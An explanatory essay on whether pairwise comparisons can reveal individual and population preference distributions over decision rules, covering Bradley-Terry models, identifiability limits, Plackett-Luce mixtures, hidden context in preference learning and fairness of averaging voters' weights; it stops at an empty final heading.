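# Internal pluralism: can pairwise comparisons reveal the full spread of preferences over a decision rule?

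## Decision rules, pairwise comparisons and two kinds of spread

A decision rule is a fixed procedure that gives an outcome for every possible case, such as which patient gets each donated kidney. Designers often want to know how other people would like a rule to work, and they commonly show a person one case at a time and ask which of two outcomes she prefers. Internal pluralism, in which a person judges rules by several priorities that each have authority for her, complicates this method. Can her answers, or those of a whole population, reveal the full spread of preferences over a rule? A very small allocation problem is enough to make this question precise.

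There are two recipients, a and b, and two goods, each of which must go to one recipient or the other. A rule F assigns an outcome F(x) to every case x. A case is one input that the rule must decide, so here each good is a case. Four rules are possible: aa gives both goods to a, ab gives the first to a and the second to b, ba does the reverse, and bb gives both to b. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of cases. Twenty cases with two outcomes each allow 1,048,576 rules, which is why hardly anyone asks people to rank rules outright.

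Researchers instead ask local pairwise comparisons, which are questions of the form "in this case, should the rule choose y or y′?" The small problem has just two of them, one for each good. In a forced comparison, the person must choose one of the two outcomes and cannot report that she is torn or does not care.

Several fields rely on comparisons of this form. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses 18,254,285 of them, about 14 from each of 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom an autonomous vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident. The same paper describes a parallel study of kidney exchange by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, in which 289 online workers compared eight simplified types of patient. Freedman's group turned the answers into weights for breaking ties between plans that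 matched equally many patients. Stakeholders of a food-donation service have made similar choices between possible recipients. In the training of language models, raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes such comparisons as a central training signal. Here the prompt is roughly the case, the response is the outcome, and the trained model is a very large rule.

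### From scores to answers

People waver. Someone who leans towards a for the first good may answer a today and b next week, and a model of her answers has to allow for that. A score-based choice model gives each outcome in a case one score, V, and treats an answer as a noisy comparison of two scores. In the best-known version, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the probability that a person chooses y over y′ is

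P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(y) − V(y′))))

The parameter β sets how closely the answers follow the scores. When β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either outcome, and when β is large, they almost always pick the higher-scoring one. Suppose that β = 10 and that giving the first good to a scores 0.05 more than giving it to b. The person then picks a with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62%. A difference of 0.2 would raise this to about 88%. Noothigattu and colleagues use a similar formula, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, in which the noise follows a normal distribution.

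The noise is useful because, if a person wavers in the way the formula describes, the frequency of her answers gives the size of the difference between her scores for two outcomes. If she never wavered, her answers would show only which outcome she scores higher. The size of the difference does not necessarily measure social value, which is why Noothigattu and colleagues object to the way the kidney study used its weights. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, the odds are nine to one, but it does not follow that the young patient has nine times the value to society.

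### Spread across people and spread within a person

Suppose a hundred people consider the two goods. Sixty want both to go to a, forty want both to go to b, and nobody is internally divided, so all the spread is between people. A preference distribution describes this spread fully by giving the share of the population that holds each possible preference. In this group, 60% hold one ranking of the four rules and 40% hold the reverse ranking.

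Now take a single person, a's sister. She would like a to do well, and she also thinks that neither recipient should go away with nothing. Each of these is a priority: one complete ranking of whole rules. A person may hold several priorities with different weights. If each priority scores the rules from 0 to 1, and the sister gives a weight of 0.3 to her brother's interest and 0.7 to the thought that nobody should go without, the scores look like this:

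| Rule | a does well | Nobody goes without | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| ab | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| ba | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A thousand people exactly like her would show no spread across the population, but each would still have two priorities that conflict over aa. The sixty and the forty disagree with each other, but none of them has conflicting priorities. Real populations presumably have both kinds of spread, which makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

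Bailey Flanigan and Michelle Si coined the term "internal pluralism" in a July 2026 preprint, where they also proposed the model of weighted priorities that the table illustrates. The model describes one person. They suggest, but do not develop, two ways it could be extended to groups: learning one shared model for the participants in a deliberation, or learning a model for each participant and then combining them. The question about populations has its own, older literature. Flanigan and Si use the weighted sum in the table's last column to measure how much is lost when a learner arrives at the wrong rule. They do not claim that the person prefers whichever rule has the highest sum.

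Philosophers use the name "value pluralism" for a similar pair of ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) separates moral value pluralism, the view that there are many different moral values, from political pluralism, which concerns the restrictions a government may put on people's freedom to act on their values. This pair matches the two kinds of spread only loosely, because moral value pluralism is a thesis about value, whereas internal pluralism describes how somebody judges. The sister could believe that every value reduces to well-being and still weigh the four rules by two priorities. The encyclopedia calls this kind of view non-foundational pluralism, meaning that there are several values at the level of choice, with one more fundamental value beneath them.

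In AI research, "pluralism" has mostly meant diversity across people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model can faithfully take on a chosen value or perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population does. The paper criticizes current training on human preferences for fitting a model to the "average" preference and treating the variation around it as noise.

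Distributional pluralism is the closest of these to a preference distribution, but it requires less. A preference distribution includes how one person's answers to different prompts are related, while a model can match a population's answers to each prompt without that information. The closest the roadmap comes to plurality within a person is Sorensen and colleagues' proposal for benchmarks that score models separately on several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and make any trade-off between them explicit. However, these objectives are part of the evaluation, and no one person has to hold them all.

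The two kinds of spread pose different problems. In the group of a hundred, a majority vote gives both goods to a, which may be unfair to the forty who want b to have both. Perhaps b should get one. Better data on what each of the hundred wants will not settle this. Somebody has to choose a fair rule for trade-offs between people and defend it to those who lose by it. Noothigattu and colleagues make this step explicit. They learn a model of each voter, merge the models into one, and apply a voting rule when a dilemma arises.

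The sister's conflict is between her own priorities, so no losing party is owed a justification. She decides how far her loyalty to a should give way to her dislike of leaving someone with nothing, and the task is to learn how she wants to settle it. A vote among her priorities would be a strange way to find out, because the heavier priority would always win, as a majority does, and she may not want that. Learning one person's preferences also comes before combining a group's. If a learner misreads each person's answers, even a fairer voting rule will be applied to preferences that nobody holds.

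### Too little data and the wrong kind of data

Both kinds of spread raise the question of what the answers can determine. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would leave only one possible value for it. Failing to learn a quantity from ten answers therefore doesn't show that it is unidentifiable, since more answers might be enough.

Ten answers are often too few to distinguish a slight preference from none. Suppose the person who favours a with probability 62% answers the same question ten times and says a six times. A fair coin comes up heads six or more times in ten tosses about 38% of the time, so she could easily have given these answers without any preference. More answers make the estimate more reliable. Saravanan and colleagues derive a bound from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, which implies that with 1,000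 independent answers the chance of misjudging the true share by more than five percentage points is at most about 1.3%.

Other gaps remain no matter how often we repeat the same questions. Someone who would always answer a for either good, whatever happened to the other, ranks aa first and bb last, but her answers don't tell us how she ranks ab against ba. We could find out by asking whether she would rather have the rule ab or the rule ba, but that question is no longer local, because the two rules differ in both cases.

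If she had wavered as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, the local answers might have been enough. If she also values a rule at the sum of its scores over the two cases, the good on which she wavers less is the one she cares more about giving to a, and that determines how she ranks ab and ba. So identifiability depends both on the questions and on assumptions about how people answer and how they value rules, which may be wrong.

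Even under the formula, the answers determine only the product of β and the difference in scores. A difference of 0.10 with β = 5 gives the same 62% as a difference of 0.05 with β = 10. This particular ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every score doesn't change the ranking of the rules.

For populations, the gaps can matter a good deal. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) gives an example of five populations that look identical in any data about two or three alternatives at a time. In one population, people's rankings of a certain alternative cluster around a single position. In three others they cluster around two positions, and in the fifth they are spread evenly. A researcher who collects only such data cannot tell consensus from division, however many people take part. Data about four alternatives at a time are enough to distinguish some of the five.

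Adding people also cannot always make up for having too few answers from each. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves this by fixing the number of times each person repeats a comparison and constructing two populations that produce the same distribution of answers, although the quantity to be estimated is positive in one and negative in the other. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, for anonymous single answers to forced comparisons, if two possible worlds give the same distribution of answers, any test for telling them apart must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. In such cases, money for a larger sample would be better spent on asking a different question or tracking which answers came from the same person.

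## The case for learning rules from pairwise comparisons

Learning rules from local comparisons is popular for good reasons, even though some gaps remain however much data we collect. Few people could write out a complete rule for allocating kidneys or donated food, but most can look at two patients or two food pantries and choose one. Noothigattu and colleagues begin with the larger obstacle that nobody has a formal statement of the correct ethical principles, which philosophers have argued about for centuries. They propose instead to collect people's opinions on particular dilemmas and combine them. Their system would decide for an autonomous vehicle only after every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed, and only if the law did not settle the matter.

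Lee, Kusbit and colleagues add in *WeBuildAI* (2019) that comparisons help people work out what they think. People who agree on a high-level principle such as fairness tend to disagree about how to build it into an algorithm, which requires exact trade-offs. By judging a series of concrete pairs, a person considers a range of situations and can adjust her views until they fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. She needs no knowledge of algorithms to do this.

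Learning a rule from comparisons can also take few questions. If a person's preference in each case doesn't depend on the other cases, and her answers are consistent, then twenty answers are enough to pick out her favourite from the million or so rules that twenty two-outcome cases allow. The designer gives each case the outcome she chose. A score fitted to her answers can also cover cases that nobody asked her about, if it depends on features of the outcome, such as a patient's age. No one could judge every accident an autonomous vehicle might face, but a score based on the number and kinds of people involved ranks the options in all of them.

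### When scores are enough

This argument assumes that what the person wants in one case doesn't depend on what the rule does in the others, and that she always leans one way or the other, so any wavering is only noise. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that score-based choice models describe exactly the people who satisfy both assumptions.

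Their proof compares rules that differ in a single case. Take any rule F, change its outcome in case x to y, and leave everything else alone. Call the result F[x→y]. If a priority gives each rule F a value u(F), the gain from choosing y over y′ in case x is

u(F[x→y]) − u(F[x→y′])

Here F is the background rule, which fixes what happens in all the other cases. A priority is perfectly separable if the gain is the same size under every background rule. Ordinary separability, which is too weak for the theorem, requires only that the gain never change sign. The sister's wish that neither recipient go without isn't even ordinarily separable, since giving the first good to a helps if b gets the second but hurts if a gets the second too.

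To allow for indecision, Flanigan and Si add up a person's weighted gains in favour of y and, separately, those in favour of y′. She is indifferent if both totals are small, and in conflict if both are substantial and close together. Two thresholds determine how small and how close the totals have to be. When both thresholds are zero, neither state can arise, and the probability that she answers y depends only on the difference between the totals.

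Their Theorem 2.3 shows that for any set of scores, there is a possible person with perfectly separable priorities and zero thresholds who answers every comparison with the probabilities the scores imply. Conversely, for any such person, there is a set of scores that reproduces her answers. The rule with the highest total score also has the highest weighted sum of her priorities, even if the learner considers only some of the possible rules.

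The first direction is easy to prove. We define a rule's value under a single priority as the sum of the rule's scores over all the cases. If two rules differ in only one case, subtracting one sum from the other cancels every other term, so the background rule does not affect the comparison.

For the second direction, we have to derive scores for single cases from the values of whole rules. Suppose a friend of *a* is considering the same two goods. She puts a weight of 0.4 on *a* doing well and 0.6 on each good going where it is more useful. The first good is more useful to *a* and the second to *b*.

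| Rule | a does well | Goods are useful | Weighted sum | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| ab | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| ba | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| bb | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

We can start from any rule, such as bb, which has a weighted sum of 0.36. Moving the first good to a turns bb into ab and raises the sum by 0.44. Moving only the second good to a turns bb into ba and lowers the sum by 0.16. Because both priorities are perfectly separable, each change is worth the same whether or not we have already made the other. So aa must be worth 0.36 + 0.44 − 0.16 = 0.64, which matches the table. With more cases, we can calculate the weighted sum of any other rule by changing one case at a time and adding up the gains and losses.

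The score for an outcome is the value of the starting rule when we set only that case to that outcome. This gives 0.80 for sending the first good to a and 0.36 for sending it to b, then 0.20 and 0.36 for the second good. The last column adds these scores for each rule. Every total is 0.36 too high because it includes the starting rule's value one extra time, but this doesn't affect the ranking because the error is the same for every rule.

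With the same scores and β = 10 in the Bradley-Terry formula, the friend sends the first good to a about 99% of the time and the second to b about 83% of the time. A learner who saw these frequencies could infer that ab is best and that aa beats bb, because she favors a for the first good more strongly than b for the second.

This helps with finding the best rule, but less with learning about internal pluralism. Imagine somebody with one priority, under which the value of each of the four rules equals the friend's weighted sum for that rule. He would answer every question with the same probabilities as she does. So even under the conditions that suit comparisons best, the answers alone cannot show whether a person has one priority or several. The learner has to know beforehand what the priorities might be.

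### Weighted features

In the linear version of the model, the learner does know this. Each outcome has a list of features, all measured from 0 to 1, and each feature corresponds to one priority, which values a rule by the average of that feature over the outcomes it chooses. The only unknowns are the weights. The score for outcome y in case x is

V(x, y) = ω₁ψ₁(x, y) + ω₂ψ₂(x, y) + … + ω_dψ_d(x, y)

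where ψ₁ is the first feature, ω₁ is its weight, and d is the number of features. Suppose someone judges kidney patients by expected benefit, time spent waiting and quality of match, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A patient with features 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 scores 0.61. Another, with 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8, scores 0.66 and gets the kidney.

The best rule repeats this calculation in every case and picks the highest score. A rule's total value is proportional to the sum of its scores in the separate cases, so maximizing the score in each case also maximizes the total. Flanigan and Si show that, with zero thresholds, linear priorities produce the same answers as commonly used linear score models, once β absorbs a difference in scale.

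Three numbers would then be enough to decide every kidney case, including those nobody has thought of yet, but only if the features are the right ones. If the person also cares whether a patient has children and the list leaves this out, the fitted weights will be a poor guide to what she wants. They will also be a poor guide if waiting time matters to her only when two patients would benefit about equally, because a weighted sum gives waiting time the same importance in every comparison.

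### The method in practice

Each Moral Machine session presents 13 dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues describe each group at risk by 23 features, including whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as elderly men, female doctors and dogs. They fit a separate set of weights to each voter's answers, then average the weights over all 1.3 million voters.

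They average because a car may have only a split second to decide. They also prove that, under their model of noise, averaging makes the choice of voting rule much less important. Many familiar voting rules treat all voters alike, treat all outcomes alike, and never penalize an outcome for gaining support. Under any such rule, the outcome with the highest average score wins or ties for first place.

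To test the fitting step, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 20 voters whose true weights they knew. The fitted models led to the same winner among five alternatives as the true weights in 84.3% of tests with 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4% with 100. The real voters gave only about 14 answers each, and the system had to estimate 23 weights from them. The researchers acknowledge that this may be too few answers to model individuals accurately, but they expect much of the error to cancel out when they combine voters. Averaging would cancel random errors, but it would not remove an error that most voters shared because they answered hastily in the same way.

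On the real data, the averaged model chose the same winner as a vote among the separate models in 98.2% of tests with two alternatives and 95.1% of tests with ten. Averaging therefore loses little, at least in this dataset. But the same models produced both winners, so the figures don't show whether the voters' models were accurate, and no one knows how the 1.3 million people would actually have voted.

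Researchers still use the Moral Machine answers in this way. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits Bradley-Terry weights to them, but with one model for each of 137 countries. Every country supplied at least 1,000 complete scenarios, so each model has far more data than one visitor could provide. But each model represents a whole country as a single voter and treats disagreement among its citizens as noise.

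Lee and colleagues worked with a much smaller group who knew the decisions firsthand. The Pittsburgh nonprofit 412 Food Rescue matches surplus food with organizations that can use it, and volunteers deliver it. Its dispatchers each had to place over 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organizations were getting 70% of the donations. Sending more food to needier places would have been fairer but could have meant longer drives for the volunteers. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff helped design an algorithm to make this trade-off. Twenty-three people took part at first, and 15 completed all the individual sessions over the course of a year.

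Participants began by comparing pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance from the donor, the local poverty rate and the time since they last received a donation. Including the last feature was clever because it brings some of the rule's past decisions into each comparison, so someone who wants donations spread around can express part of that preference when choosing between two recipients.

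The researchers fitted a linear model to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own rule by setting how many points each feature should earn. Those who did then saw both models, with examples of the decisions each would make, and chose the one that best reflected their beliefs. In the finished system, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking, combines the rankings.

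The participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. When Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on past donations, it distributed them more equitably than the dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the food project, report that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and that the fitted models predicted answers with roughly 90% accuracy.

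These results are encouraging for the procedure as a whole, but they are weaker evidence for comparisons in particular, because participants could also write a rule and keep whichever model they preferred. Lee and colleagues also found that the way people build their models may influence the beliefs they express. If so, a person's confidence in a model does not show that it captures beliefs they already held. And if comparisons help people form their views, someone may no longer agree with her first few answers by the end of 100 questions, yet a model with one fixed set of weights has to fit all of her answers.

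Freedman's kidney study broke ties between plans by adding up fitted weights. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the probability of preferring one type of patient to another was proportional to the first type's weight, and the plan with the largest total weight won.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, however, a score is the logarithm of such a weight (taking β = 1), and by Theorem 2.3 we should add scores. Suppose we treat each match as a separate case. One plan matches patients with weights of 9 and 1, and another matches two patients with weights of 4 each. The first plan has the higher total weight (10 to 8), but the second has the higher total score (2.77 to 2.20). The same answers could therefore support either plan, depending on how we think a person's wavering relates to what she values.

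### Predicting answers and recovering weights

A model can predict a person's answers well and still have the wrong weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies both prediction and weight recovery for linear scores. It begins with passive learning, in which the learner doesn't control which pairs the person compares.

Passive prediction is fairly easy if the person answers without noise. The number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and halving the acceptable error rate roughly doubles it. Noise can make prediction far harder. If nearly all the pairs are close calls, the answers are little better than coin flips, and the learner may need an impractical number of them. Ge and colleagues prove that the number becomes manageable again under the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller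 models if the pairs are spread out enough.

Recovering the weights can be impossible even without noise. Suppose patients have two features, and in every pair one patient is better on both. A person with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 will always choose the better patient, and so will someone with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The learner could predict every answer without knowing which of the two people gave it. But suppose the next pair has one patient with features 0.8 and 0.2 and another with 0.3 and 0.9. The first person scores them at 0.74 and 0.36, while the second scores them at 0.26 and 0.84, so they would choose different patients. The 90% accuracy in the food study is therefore reassuring mainly for decisions that resemble the questions people answered.

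Noise can help here. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two people would choose the same option from a pair at different rates, which would distinguish them. Ge and colleagues, extending a result by Banghua Zhu and others, show that a learner can recover the weights from passive data if the noise has a suitable known form and the pairs vary enough in every feature. Without such assumptions, the learner generally needs to use active learning, which means choosing the questions.

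With two features whose weights sum to 1, the only unknown is the weight on the first. The first question asks a person to choose between a patient who is better by 0.5 on the first feature and one who is better by 0.5 on the second. The answer shows whether this weight is above or below 0.5. If it is above, the next question compares an advantage of 0.25 on the first feature with one of 0.75 on the second, which tests whether the weight exceeds 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth. With more features, the method repeats this search along each dimension, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

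If the person's answers vary, Ge and colleagues have the learner repeat each question and use the majority answer. When the answers divide almost evenly, the learner infers that the two scores are nearly equal and that the weights are close to the values being tested. This uses an even split efficiently, unless her answers are mixed because she is torn. Invented pairs can also be hard to interpret, a common criticism of active learning that Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that researchers have generated informative artificial examples for tasks such as classifying text.

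They also point out that developers of language models often construct and curate the pairs of responses that raters compare, which is closer to active than to passive learning. In July 2026, Flanigan and Si still described pairwise comparisons as a dominant way of learning preferences for these models. The choice of pairs matters as much here as for kidneys. If one response in every pair were both more helpful and less harmful than the other, raters' choices would not show how much helpfulness they would give up to avoid harm.

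## Why one answer per person leaves a population's spread open

Choosing good pairs helps when one person answers many questions. In many datasets, though, each person answers only one, or nobody records which answers came from the same person. From such data, a learner can find at most the share of people who prefer one outcome to the other in each pair, and very different populations can produce the same shares.

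Suppose one kidney could go to patient a, b or c. In a polarized town, half the people rank the patients a, b, c from first to last, and the other half rank them c, b, a. In a mixed town, all six possible rankings are equally common. Whichever two patients we ask about, both towns split 50-50. But b is nobody's last choice in the polarized town, while a third of the people in the mixed town rank b last. A hospital that wanted to avoid anyone's last choice would have a good reason to choose b in the polarized town but not in the mixed one.

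The towns look alike because opposite rankings cancel out. A person who ranks the options abc and another who ranks them cba together add one vote to each side of every comparison. The same is true of acb and bca, and of bac and cab. Swapping one of these opposed pairs of people for another therefore changes none of the percentages. With three options, any two populations with the same percentages differ only in which opposed pairs they contain.

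Asking each person a second question would let us tell the towns apart. In the polarized town, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c, compared with only a third of those who prefer a to b in the mixed town. We can't learn how these preferences are linked from single anonymous answers, however many we collect.

### Counting the missing information

With n options there are n! possible rankings. The shares of the population holding each ranking must add up to 100%, so n! − 1 of those shares are free to vary. The answers supply only n(n − 1)/2 percentages, one for each pair.

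| Options | Free shares of rankings | Pairwise percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 |
| 5 | 119 | 10 |
| 6 | 719 | 15 |

For any two options a and b, the percentage of people who prefer a to b is the total share of all the rankings with a above b. Four options have six pairs and 24 possible rankings, whose shares must sum to 100%, so we have six equations for 23 unknowns. If every ranking has at least a few supporters, we can always move some people between rankings without changing any of the six percentages.

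Sometimes only one mix of rankings fits the percentages. If everyone puts a first and people split 60-40 between b and c, then 60% must rank the patients abc and 40% acb. The percentages can be ambiguous when people disagree about several comparisons, which is also when a designer would most like to know which preferences occur together.

The gap is wider for decision rules. Suppose a rule covers k cases with two possible outcomes each, and nobody's wish in one case depends on the others, so k answers would reveal a person's favourite rule. There are 2^k possible rules, so the shares of people who favour each one include 2^k − 1 independent numbers. If each person anonymously answers about one case, we learn only one percentage per case. With ten cases, 10 percentages would have to determine 1,023 shares. Complete rankings of the rules would involve even more unknowns.

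This matters even with two goods and two recipients, a and b. In one village, half the people want a to have both goods and half want b to have both. In another, half want ab (the first good to a and the second to b) and half want ba. Both villages are split 50-50 over who should get each good. Yet everyone in the first village wants one recipient to get both goods, while everyone in the second wants each recipient to get one.

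The difficulty remains even when there are clear majorities. Suppose there is a third good, and three equal groups favour aab, aba and baa. For each good, two-thirds of the people want a to have it. A designer who follows the majority on each good arrives at aaa, which is nobody's favourite rule. The percentages would be the same if two-thirds of the people wanted aaa and the rest wanted bbb.

### Assuming a few groups

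A real population may divide into two or three groups whose members hold similar views, which would leave far fewer unknowns than these counts allow. Statisticians often describe such groups with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to whole rankings.

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) explains the Plackett-Luce model with balls in a bag. Each option is a ball with a positive value, and the values sum to 1. We draw the balls one at a time, and the chance of drawing each remaining ball is its value divided by the total value still in the bag. The order of drawing is the ranking. If a, b and c have values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of the ranking abc is 0.5 × 0.3/0.5, or 0.3. When two balls are left, the chance of drawing each one first follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with each value proportional to the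 exponential of β times a score.

A mixture of k Plackett-Luce models describes a population of k groups. Each group has its own values and makes up some share of the population. Zhao and colleagues prove that such a mixture is not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options, even if everybody ranks all of them. Two groups can therefore be ambiguous with three options, and three groups with five. The construction in their proof yields examples like this one:

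| Population | Group's share | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| X | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Y | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Y | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In both populations, 52% of people rank a first, about 29% rank a second and about 19% rank a last, with b and c equally likely to take either of the other places. All six complete rankings are therefore exactly as common in X as in Y. But a fifth of the people in Y belong to a group that ranks a last more often than not, and X has no such group. A researcher who fitted two groups to these rankings could wrongly report such a group in X or miss the one in Y.

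The general proof follows the same pattern. If every option but one has the same value within a group, only the position of the remaining option matters, and 2k − 1 options allow only 2k − 1 positions. The probabilities for any 2k such groups must then satisfy a linear equation. Zhao and colleagues show that this equation has k groups on each side, so two different populations produce identical rankings.

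This result shows only that some mixtures have a double, and most may not. Complete rankings of four or more options always identify two groups. With six or more options, Zhao and colleagues prove that doubles are exceptional as long as there aren't too many groups (up to two for six options and up to six for eight). They still urge caution about interpreting fitted groups. In 2008, Gormley and Murphy fitted four groups to voters' rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted them as voting blocs. Neither of these identifiability results covers four groups and five candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit the same votes equally well.

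Complete rankings also contain much more information than pairwise comparisons. The non-identifiability theorem in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) implies that pairwise comparisons alone cannot always identify even two groups, however many options there are. Adding people's first choices from the whole list doesn't remove the ambiguity. Again, this means that some pairs of groups would produce the same data as a different pair, which extra assumptions about the groups might exclude.

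*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two populations rank four responses differently but give the same results when asked to rank any three. In the first population, half of the raters rank the responses ABCD and half rank them BADC. In the second, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. If we ask about A, B and C, half the raters in either population answer ABC and half answer BAC.

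The raters disagree about whether A is better than B and whether C is better than D. The populations differ only in how raters combine these two opinions, and no set of three responses contains both pairs. The two villages had the same problem, with the goods in place of the pairs. So a researcher could assume exactly two groups of equal size and no noise, and still be unable to identify them from rankings of three options.

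Li and colleagues also tested how well a mixture model could sort simulated rankings into the right groups. They trained a small language model on rankings of two to eight responses, with two to four groups. When there were three or four groups, the model sorted pairwise comparisons no better than chance, but it could recover the groups from longer rankings. This is one synthetic experiment, but it suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to carefully constructed doubles.

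To remedy this, they lengthen real rankings with responses generated by a base language model, which they place below all the responses that people ranked. They prove that mixtures over the longer rankings are identifiable if enough of the added responses have distinct scores. However, the placement is an assumption, since nobody ranked the added responses. When Li and colleagues checked it with trained ranking models, over 81% of the added responses scored below the existing ones, so the assumption is plausible but sometimes wrong. Any new information about the groups depends on it, because the raters provided no additional data.

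### One score for everyone

Developers often fit one set of Bradley-Terry scores to everyone's answers without dividing people into groups, and treat disagreement as noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". Examples include who is answering and, if some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, which instruction each rater followed.

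They prove that, with unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. An option's Borda count here is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. This happens because, at the best fit (leaving aside a small penalty on large scores), the model predicts as many total wins for each option as it actually had. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher score.

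In both the polarized and the mixed town, every patient wins half of all comparisons, so all three get the same score. We would expect the same result if everyone were indifferent, although nobody in either town is.

The Borda ranking can also depart from what a majority wants. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The people who value b at 1 are all among those who value a at 0. A majority prefers a to each of the other options, but the Borda ranking puts b first.

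| Option | Average value | Share preferring it to each alternative | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 60% over b, 60% over c | 60% |
| b | 2.8 | 40% over a, 90% over c | 65% |
| c | 2 | 40% over a, 10% over b | 25% |

Most people prefer a to either alternative, and a also has by far the highest average value, but the fitted model puts b first. That might be a sensible compromise, since four people in ten rank a last and nobody ranks b last. The problem is that the designer never chose to compromise, because the voting rule came with the fitting method.

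A designer who wanted another voting rule might not be able to apply it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a rule awarding points for each position in a ranking can be computed from pairwise percentages only if the points rise in equal steps, as in the Borda count. A rule that picks the option with the fewest last places would choose b in the polarized town and declare a tie in the mixed one, so it can't be calculated from the percentages. The designer could still use majority votes between pairs, which require only the percentages.

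The percentages also don't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose a is worth 0 to everyone, and b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. Then b is better on average. If b is instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, a is better on average, but people still split 50-50. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this pair of cases to prove that no learning method can always rank options by average value from comparisons with hidden context.

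This can hurt minorities with a lot at stake. The same paper describes a hypothetical AI assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on the applicants' comparisons would teach the assistant to mention the grant less often, which would benefit most users slightly but seriously hurt students who need the money. Giving more weight to extreme preferences would help here, though Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous in other settings.

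### Minorities and averaged weights

Even if a designer knew everyone's preferences, averaging them could be unfair. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how Noothigattu and colleagues average voters' weights. They imagine a majority and a minority with different weights, and assume that everyone within a group agrees. They also assume that people can report their weights directly, so the weights don't have to be learned from comparisons.

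We can picture each group's weights as an arrow. If the groups' arrows point in nearly the same direction, they agree about most cases, and if the arrows point in opposite directions, they disagree about all of them. Feffer and colleagues give each arrow the same length and average them according to the size of the groups. Only the direction of the average affects decisions. When possible outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, their formula gives the following results for a minority of 30%:

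| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 6% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority gets almost exactly its proportional share when the groups barely disagree, but much less when they disagree about most things, which is when it most needs protection from the average. This is because, as the two groups' arrows approach opposite directions, adding the minority's arrow mostly shortens the majority's and hardly turns it.

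Averaging is better for the minority than simple majority rule, because the majority would win every dispute if these groups voted separately on every dilemma. Proportional influence is a more demanding standard than majority rule.

Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can report weights that bring the average exactly to its own position. Whenever the groups settle into a stable pair of fixed reports, the majority wins every dispute. (No such pair exists if the groups are close in size and nearly opposed.)

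They also discuss picking one person at random and using that person's weights. This would give the minority a chance proportional to its size and remove any reason to lie, but it would leave a momentous decision to luck. Taking the median of each weight also removes any reason to lie, but in their two-group model the majority then wins every time, even when everybody is honest.

### Matching the percentages

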